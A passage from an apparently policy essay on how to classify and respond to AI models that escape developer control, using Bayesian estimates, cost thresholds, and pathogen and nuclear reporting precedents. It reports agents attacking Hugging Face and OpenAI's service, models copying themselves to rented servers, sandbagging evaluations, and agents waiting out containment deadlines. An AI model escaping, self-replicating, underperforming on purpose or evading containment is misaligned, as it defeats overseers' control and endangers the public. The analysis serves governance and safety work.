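If testing is impossible, investigators can still look at what the system has done. Its successes set a lower bound on its ability, but it may also be able to do things it never tried. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to find out how a scorer worked. Hiding copies of themselves around the world would not have helped with that, so their conduct does not show whether they could have done it.

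Even the lower bound needs care, because the July attack shows what about 700 agents could do together, which may be more than any of them could do alone. Investigators also have to separate skill from luck. The agents used passwords that people had left exposed on the internet, which takes little skill, but they also exploited previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's software service, which takes a lot. Investigators can reasonably infer ability from a success, whether or not the models had reached OpenAI's Critical level, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the agent on the rented server can do only the odd coding jobs it did there.

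Repeated failure is more informative than inactivity. An agent that spends weeks trying to break into neighbouring servers without success is probably a poor hacker, unless it is failing on purpose.

### The escape as evidence

An escape is evidence of ability, because capable models may be better at getting out. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are capable of great harm, and that 20% of these escape, compared with 2% of the 900 weak ones. Then 20 capable models and 18 weak ones escape, so about 53% of the escaped models are capable.

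Now suppose a configuration error lets capable and weak models escape at the same rate. If half of each group escapes, 50 capable models and 450 weak ones get out. The proportion of capable models is still 10%, so this kind of escape is no evidence that a model is capable.

Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

odds that an escaped model is capable = odds before the escape × (escape rate of capable models ÷ escape rate of weak models)

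In the first example, the odds before the escape are 1 to 9 and the ratio of escape rates is 10, so the odds afterwards are 10 to 9. The ratio depends on how the model got out, so investigators should try to establish that. It is close to 1 for Anthropic's test agents, which reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake. It is much higher for an escape through a previously unknown flaw. If 20% of capable models but only 0.1% of weak ones could escape that way, then with the same starting odds, a model that did so would have about a 96% chance of being capable.

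The ratio can also fall below 1. If developers guard their strongest models so well that only 1% escape, compared with 2% of weak models, the probability that an escaped model is capable drops to about 5%. The starting odds matter just as much. If only one model in a hundred is capable, a ratio of 10 gives a probability of about 9% instead of 53%. The starting odds for an unidentified agent could be that low, since it might be any of the small open models people run on their own machines.

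Both the any-escape rule and the capability rule count only systems that persist, and persistence is also evidence of capability. Suppose half of capable models survive a determined attempt to stop them, but only one in twenty weak models does. If a model that escaped through a configuration error had a 10% chance of being capable, surviving such an attempt would raise that chance to about 53%. This strengthens the case for the any-escape rule, because the escapes it counts would be more dangerous than escapes in general. But if the model survived only because its hosting company ignored complaints, the probability would stay at 10%.

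### Acting under doubt

Responders may have to act before anyone has identified the model. One way to decide is to compare the expected benefit of a full response with its cost, and to respond fully when:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, *L* is the loss that a full response would avert if the system is dangerous, and *C* is the cost of the response. If the response costs $100 million and would avert a loss of $10 billion, it is justified when *p* is above 1%. For scale, ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that the CEO, Clement Delangue, had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences. That computing was for future protection, not for responding to one escape.

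*L* includes only the loss that the response would prevent. If a full response works half the time, *L* falls by half and the threshold rises to 2%.

The formula compares a full response with doing nothing, but responders can often investigate first. Suppose *p* is 10%, and a day's investigation costs $1 million and always gives the right answer. Responders who wait will need the full response only one time in ten, so they will spend $11 million on average instead of $100 million. Waiting is better if a dangerous model would do less than about $890 million in damage during that day. A $1 million cost is plausible, since Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days at OpenAI, but they had access to the company's records and staff.

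The assumption that the investigation is always right is much less plausible. Wrongly clearing one dangerous model in ten would add $100 million to the expected losses (10% × 10% × $10 billion) and cancel out the saving. Sandbagging and the elicitation gap could cause such errors, so it may be better to respond at once. If *p* were 2%, the same error rate would add only $20 million, and investigating first would still be worthwhile unless the model could do a lot of damage in a day.

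This approach often leads to the same response as treating every persistent escape as a catastrophe. Responders could seldom show that *p* was below 1% for an unidentified system, so they would usually respond fully. But they could make an exception for a model they had identified and tested thoroughly. Suppose the developer has the same weights as the agent on the rented server, and the model can do nothing dangerous even after training on correct demonstrations. If that brings *p* down to 0.1%, a full response would cost ten times what it could be expected to save.

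The formula therefore supports setting a low threshold for the probability of danger and presuming that unidentified systems exceed it. It would support a full response to every persistent escape only if no investigation could bring *p* below 1%. It also does not determine what to call the event. Firefighters clear a building when someone smells gas, but they don't record an explosion if they find no leak.

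### When the probabilities are guesses

After a real escape, people would have to guess both *p* and *L*, because the research literature does not provide the numbers. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and judged loss of control to be "weakly plausible", but they stress that the phrase describes the strength of the evidence and is not a probability.

If experts' estimates of *p* range from 0.1% to 10%, some experts who use the formula will conclude that a full response is justified and others that it isn't. Estimates of *L* can matter even more. Someone who thinks the possible loss is $10 trillion will lower the threshold to 0.001%, and then almost any escape will justify a full response. This would seem to support the any-escape rule, but only because of an estimate of *L* that nobody can check.

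Mistakes add up when responders use the formula repeatedly. The earlier invented example had 20 harmless-looking persistent escapes a year, and responding fully to all of them would cost $2 billion. If *p* is really 1%, the responses avert $2 billion in losses on average, so they break even. If *p* is 0.05%, they avert only $100 million.

Experience would correct only the largest errors in estimating *p*. Suppose responders recover the model each time and find that none of the first 100 was dangerous. If *p* were 10%, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 38,000, so they could confidently reject that estimate. But if *p* were 1%, the chance would be 37%. At 20 escapes a year, these 100 cases would take five years to accumulate and would still not show whether *p* was above or below the threshold.

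The record would probably be biased as well. Uuk and colleagues warn that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents or trace them to their source, so the escapes that responders investigate could be less dangerous than the ones they miss. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Uuk and colleagues recommend sustained investment in better tests in the meantime. Such tests would help most with models that developers can identify and examine, and much less with an unknown agent on someone else's server.

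## Graded scales and conditional rules

The any-escape rule and the capability rule each give a single yes-or-no answer, which people have to use for every purpose. Someone who finds the any-escape rule too broad and the capability rule too slow could adopt one of four intermediate rules. Three invented cases, in which nobody has been hurt, show how these rules differ.

- **The forgotten agent** is the small one on the rented server, some months later. Its company cancelled its passwords, assumed that this had worked and forgot about it. The host would switch it off if anyone asked.
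- **The slow copier** is a mid-level open model that escaped from the person running it. It has 40 copies at a dozen hosting companies in several countries, and the number grows by 5% a month.
- **The frontier copies** are three working copies of a leading developer's unreleased model. The model put them on rented computers yesterday. The developer has located all three but has not yet managed to shut them down.

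The any-escape rule counts all three cases as catastrophes if one failed attempt to stop the forgotten agent is enough to make it persistent. The capability rule counts the frontier copies but not the forgotten agent. Whether it counts the slow copier depends on the capability level it sets.

### Reporting every escape

Under a reporting rule, anyone who discovers an escape must report it to a named authority within a fixed time, whatever the model can do and whether or not it has hurt anyone. The authority calls the escape a catastrophe only if it meets a stricter test, such as a 1% chance of causing at least $10 billion in damage. All three cases would have to be reported, but the frontier copies would probably meet the stricter test, the slow copier probably would not yet, and the forgotten agent would not. The rule would also have covered the Gemini incident that Google judged it did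 not need to disclose.

The United States has a similar duty for dangerous pathogens. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold certain germs and toxins, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. The program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3* page defines a release as an event in which a worker was exposed or the material got past the laboratory's primary barriers. Even if nobody falls ill, laboratories must report a release immediately, and the program's *FAQ* gives them seven days to submit the complete form.

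In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases. It agreed that 42 posed little or no risk of exposing anyone. The other 231 did expose workers, and laboratories provided health services, such as monitoring or antibiotics, to 945 people. Nobody fell ill. If the government had called every release a catastrophe, it would have counted 273 that year. The reports were still useful because they allowed exposed people to get treatment before they had symptoms. That treatment may have prevented illness, so the record does not show that unreported releases would be harmless.

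This precedent supports combining a wide duty to report with a narrow definition of catastrophe. But the duty works only if somebody notices the release, and nobody is watching the forgotten agent. The pathogen programme partly addresses this by extending the duty to laboratories that never meant to handle a listed pathogen. These laboratories submitted 190 of the 273 reports and accounted for 876 of the 945 people involved. Typically, staff work on a patient's sample at an open bench and only later learn that it contains a listed pathogen. A law on AI could extend the duty to hosting companies in the same way, but they have no equivalent of the laboratory tests that identify anthrax, and an escaped agent would look to them like any other paying customer.

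The comparison also fails because the American duty covers only pathogens on an official list. Officials can draw up such a list because a pathogen's danger is fairly stable and they can learn about it from past outbreaks. Even so, the list can lag behind outbreaks. SARS spread around the world in 2003, but the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) added the virus only nine years later. At the end of 2024, the list covered the virus that causes COVID-19 only if a laboratory had combined it with parts of the original SARS virus.

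A list of dangerous AI models would go out of date much faster than a list of dangerous pathogens. In the Palisade Research tests, Claude models went from rarely producing a working copy to usually doing so in only nine months. Requiring people to report escapes by every model would avoid the need for a list, but the rule would apply to far more people. Only 230 organisations held registrations for listed pathogens at the end of 2024, whereas anyone can download an open model.

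### Grading the failure of a barrier

An authority that receives these reports needs names for the escapes that fall short of catastrophe. Nuclear regulators have had such names since 1990, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened experts to design the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. The IAEA's *INES: The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) describes seven levels, of which Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". The designers intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. A single death from radiation is rated Level 4, and the Chernobyl accident is rated Level 7.

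Officials separately rate the effect on people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside a major facility, and the failure of measures that should have prevented an accident. They use the highest of the three ratings. If safety measures failed but nothing else happened, the rating cannot exceed Level 3, a "serious incident". This maximum is lower when the worst possible outcome is milder. It is Level 2 if that outcome is a Level 4 accident, and Level 1 if that outcome is Level 2.

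If regulators rated escapes this way, the frontier copies might be at Level 3, the slow copier at Level 1 or 2 and the forgotten agent at Level 1. None of the three would yet be rated an accident.

A defender of the any-escape rule could reply that an accident can reach the scale's upper levels without a large release. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is rated Level 5. In a worked example that closely resembles it, more than 10% of the reactor's fuel melts, but the largest possible dose to anyone outside the plant is 0.8 millisieverts, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. The IAEA explains that after a core melts, only the remaining containment prevents a very large release. If the scale had no special provision for barriers, such an accident would be rated Level 3, the same as a near miss.

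That reasoning resembles the argument for counting an escape as a catastrophe before it does damage. But the IAEA applies the provision only to facilities that could have a release at Level 5 or above, so damage to a barrier counts as an accident only if enough dangerous material is behind it. The precedent therefore supports counting escapes by dangerous models, but not the forgotten agent's escape.

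Nuclear officials can usually measure or calculate how much radioactive material a site holds, and the material cannot deliberately evade them. The IAEA excludes malicious acts from its scale, but an AI model that hides from its pursuers is more like an intruder than a leak. To grade escapes, officials would still need to estimate the worst that each model could do, although an error may move an event by only one level.

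### Presuming danger for a limited time

The capability rule could also presume that an escaped model is dangerous. An unsanctioned persistent system would count as exceeding the stated level as soon as it was first reported. A body that the law names in advance, such as a national AI security institute, could clear the system on evidence about the model, its tools and the number of copies. If the body did not clear it within 14 days, the escape would be recorded as a catastrophe.

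The pathogen rules have a similar presumption. A laboratory can ask for an exemption for a weakened strain, but the strain stays under the rules until the Federal Select Agent Program decides in writing that it poses no severe threat. The programme's *FAQ* says the rules apply again if anyone later restores the strain's virulence. The programme's agricultural division received one new exemption request in 2024, for a strain of African swine fever virus, and refused it.

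This supports putting the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is harmless, and reopening the case if someone retrains it or it switches to another model. But the laboratory can study the strain in its freezer for years before asking, while a judge with 14 days might never obtain a copy of the escaped model.

The presumption would still apply to the frontier copies, because the developer could test identical weights and would probably confirm the danger. To clear the slow copier, the judge would have to recover a copy, identify the model, check that nobody had altered it and estimate what 40 copies could do together. The forgotten agent would be easy to clear if somebody traced it to its company. If nobody did, its escape would count as a catastrophe from day 15, even though it is the least dangerous of the three systems.

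The verdict therefore depends partly on how easily investigators can identify a system. The earlier invented example had 20 harmless persistent escapes a year and one dangerous escape a century. If the judge cleared 80% of the harmless ones in time, four false catastrophes a year would remain, or about 400 for every real one, compared with 2,000 under the any-escape rule.

The presumption could instead lapse on day 15, but then a developer might avoid an adverse finding by delaying its records. A better solution is to call such cases "unresolved". Nuclear officials do something similar when they publish a provisional rating early in an event, then a final rating with an explanation of any difference. However, the IAEA expects the provisional rating to reflect what has happened so far, even if a large release is still possible. So the practice is a precedent for quick ratings that officials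 can revise, but not for a presumption of danger.

Containment should not end automatically on day 15, whatever happens to the label. Gruetzemacher distinguishes "circuit breakers", which act automatically and reset quickly after an accident, from measures against a system that is resisting control. Responders should keep the latter in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because an agent could wait out a fixed end date.

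### Measuring the cost of regaining control

A recovery-cost rule adds a dollar threshold to the international report's definition of loss of control. An escape counts as a catastrophe, whatever the model's capability, if regaining control would cost more than a stated sum, such as $1 billion, or would be impossible.

None of the three cases would count today. Stopping the forgotten agent takes one request to its host. Removing the slow copier means persuading a dozen companies, which is tedious but would cost far less than a billion dollars. The frontier copies are on three known machines, so they are still in what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", the period before a capable system has spread.

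If the frontier copies doubled every day, there would be 384 of them after a week, while the slow copier would still have about 40. The rule would count the frontier model only after the easiest time to stop it had passed. Officials could avoid this by estimating what recovery would cost after a week's delay, but they would then have to judge how fast the model could spread, which depends on its capability.

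Recovery cost also depends on how well people respond. The IAEA dealt with a similar problem in rating accidents by radiation dose. In one of its worked examples, about half of a reactor's fuel pins fail and the police evacuate everyone within two kilometres, so nobody receives more than 1 millisievert. The event would be Level 0 if judged by dose, but officials put it at Level 4 because the accident levels are based on the amount of material released, which evacuation does not change.

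A rule for AI could likewise count the copies a model had made and the countries they had reached, rather than the cost of the clean-up. A serious escape would then not look trivial just because the response was efficient. But the rule would still underrate the frontier copies on the first day, because there are only three of them.

### A proxy settled before the event

The quickest of the four rules to apply uses a figure recorded before the escape. Under this rule, an escape counts as a catastrophe if the model reached a stated threshold in its last evaluation, or if its developer used more than a stated amount of computation to train it. If the computation threshold were 10^26 operations, as in California's law, the frontier copies would probably count as soon as anyone identified them. The forgotten agent would not count, and the slow copier probably wouldn't either.

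Nuclear officials use such a figure for lost radioactive sources, like those in hospital machines. They divide the source's activity, A, by a standard value for its material, D, above which a source could severely injure someone if mishandled. The result determines the source's category, which determines the rating if the source goes missing.

| Category | A ÷ D | Worst possible outcome | Rating if lost and not recovered |
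|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Level 5 | Level 3 |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Level 4 | Level 2 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Level 2 | Level 1 |

A radioactive source with 50 times the standard activity is in Category 2, so its loss is rated Level 2, whoever lost it. Officials do not have to guess where it is or who might pick it up. If they later find the source, they can raise or lower the rating according to how long it was missing and whether it exposed anyone. When one failure, such as a fire in a storeroom, could affect several sources, officials use their combined activity. Under a similar rule for AI, officials could assess all of a model's copies together.

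The method works because a source's activity is closely related to the harm it can do and declines at a known rate. Training computation is a much looser guide to what a model can do. Developers learn to get more from the same computation, so a model below the threshold may eventually match an older one above it. An evaluation measures ability more directly, but it too becomes outdated if the agent switches to a stronger model.

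Regulators could let evaluations expire after, say, six months, and then presume the model dangerous until someone retested it. This would account for improvements in tools since the last test, but not for an agent that had replaced its model without anyone noticing, or for one that officials couldn't identify. Officials who find an unidentified radioactive source can measure the radiation, work out which material it contains and estimate its category, but no instrument can do this for a model on a stranger's server.

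The recorded figure could describe where a system was deployed, what tools it had and what permissions it was given, instead of its ability. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting these three things to prevent loss of control, because they think researchers understand the role of capabilities too poorly to base policy on them. A developer usually has records of all three, and the records would show which passwords an escaped agent might have taken. But permissions stop limiting an agent once it has escaped, so the records are better evidence of what it could do on the first day than a year later.

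### Matching the rule to its use

The IAEA warns officials not to use the event scale to decide on emergency measures, or to rate an event by how drastic the response was. Authorities may reasonably evacuate a town as a precaution and then find that little radioactive material escaped. Separating ratings from response decisions would also help with AI, because responders, risk analysts and forecasters need different things from a definition.

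Responders need an early trigger, and they can tolerate false alarms if the first measures are cheap and easy to undo. The earlier calculation for acting under doubt suggests that they should presume danger, but they also need to know what evidence triggers that presumption. The IAEA recommends that each nuclear plant decide in advance which symptoms, such as radioactivity in the cooling water, will indicate damaged fuel, because the damage itself is hard to measure. An AI developer could likewise decide that an unexplained transfer as large as its model's weights will count as an escape until someone shows otherwise. The warning levels that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose could prompt wider preparations, since these levels start to rise well before anyone measures harm.

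Risk analysts usually have more time, and they need an endpoint that tracks harm, such as damage of a stated size. Reports of lesser escapes still help them estimate how often an escape leads to damage. In the pathogen figures, none of the 231 exposures in 2024 caused illness. If the exposures were independent and equally risky, the chance of illness per exposure was probably below about 1.3%, since a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. Analysts who counted only illnesses would not have had the number of exposures needed for this estimate, and those who counted every release as a disaster would have greatly overestimated the harm.

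The same calculation would be less reliable for AI. Analysts could infer little about the next escape by a frontier model from a hundred harmless escapes by small models, so they would have to group the reports by capability. The most dangerous group would then have the fewest reports.

Forecasters need an event that outsiders can check. They might ask, "Before the end of 2027, will a developer publicly confirm that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations ran for seven days on computers that the developer could not control?" The people judging the outcome would not have to test the model or estimate any damage. But the answer would depend partly on whether companies disclose escapes, so a year in which companies kept escapes secret would look safe. Similarly, the IAEA discourages comparisons of safety between countries because countries differ in how they report minor events to the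 public.

### Whether several labels bring back the ambiguity

The any-escape rule is appealing partly because it leaves little to argue about. A system with several labels has several boundaries, each of which a company can contest. Stix and colleagues say that none of the boundaries in their scheme is exact, and Gruetzemacher calls the lines between the three classes of response grey. The same escape might also be reportable, presumed dangerous and not a catastrophe at once, so executives could quote the mildest label while campaigners quoted the most alarming one.

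The best reply is that each use can have its own bright line. Whether a model's weights have left the company is a yes-or-no question, and so is whether 14 days have passed. The first is enough to decide whether to report. Judging how much damage an escape could do is still difficult, but nobody has to do it before reporting the escape or starting to contain it. Under a single definition, people would argue about that judgement every time they needed to act, or would avoid the argument by treating the forgotten agent like the frontier copies.

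Clear procedures also leave less room for argument. Countries that use the nuclear scale appoint national officers to post ratings, and the manual gives these officers flowcharts and dozens of worked examples. Some discretion remains, since evidence of a poor safety culture can raise a rating by a level. The IAEA also acknowledges that events at the boundary between Level 0 and Level 1 are difficult to rate consistently. This inconsistency does little harm, because the scale does not determine who must report an event or who should be evacuated.

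The reply is weaker if people use a label for a purpose it wasn't meant for. A forecasting question about escapes might resolve "yes", and newspapers might then report that a catastrophe had occurred. A legislature might attach a penalty to a provisional rating, which would give companies a reason to contest the rating. Plain names such as "reportable escape" and "unresolved escape" would make the first mistake less likely. To prevent the second, the law would have to specify that neither label carries a penalty, while still punishing companies that fail to report.
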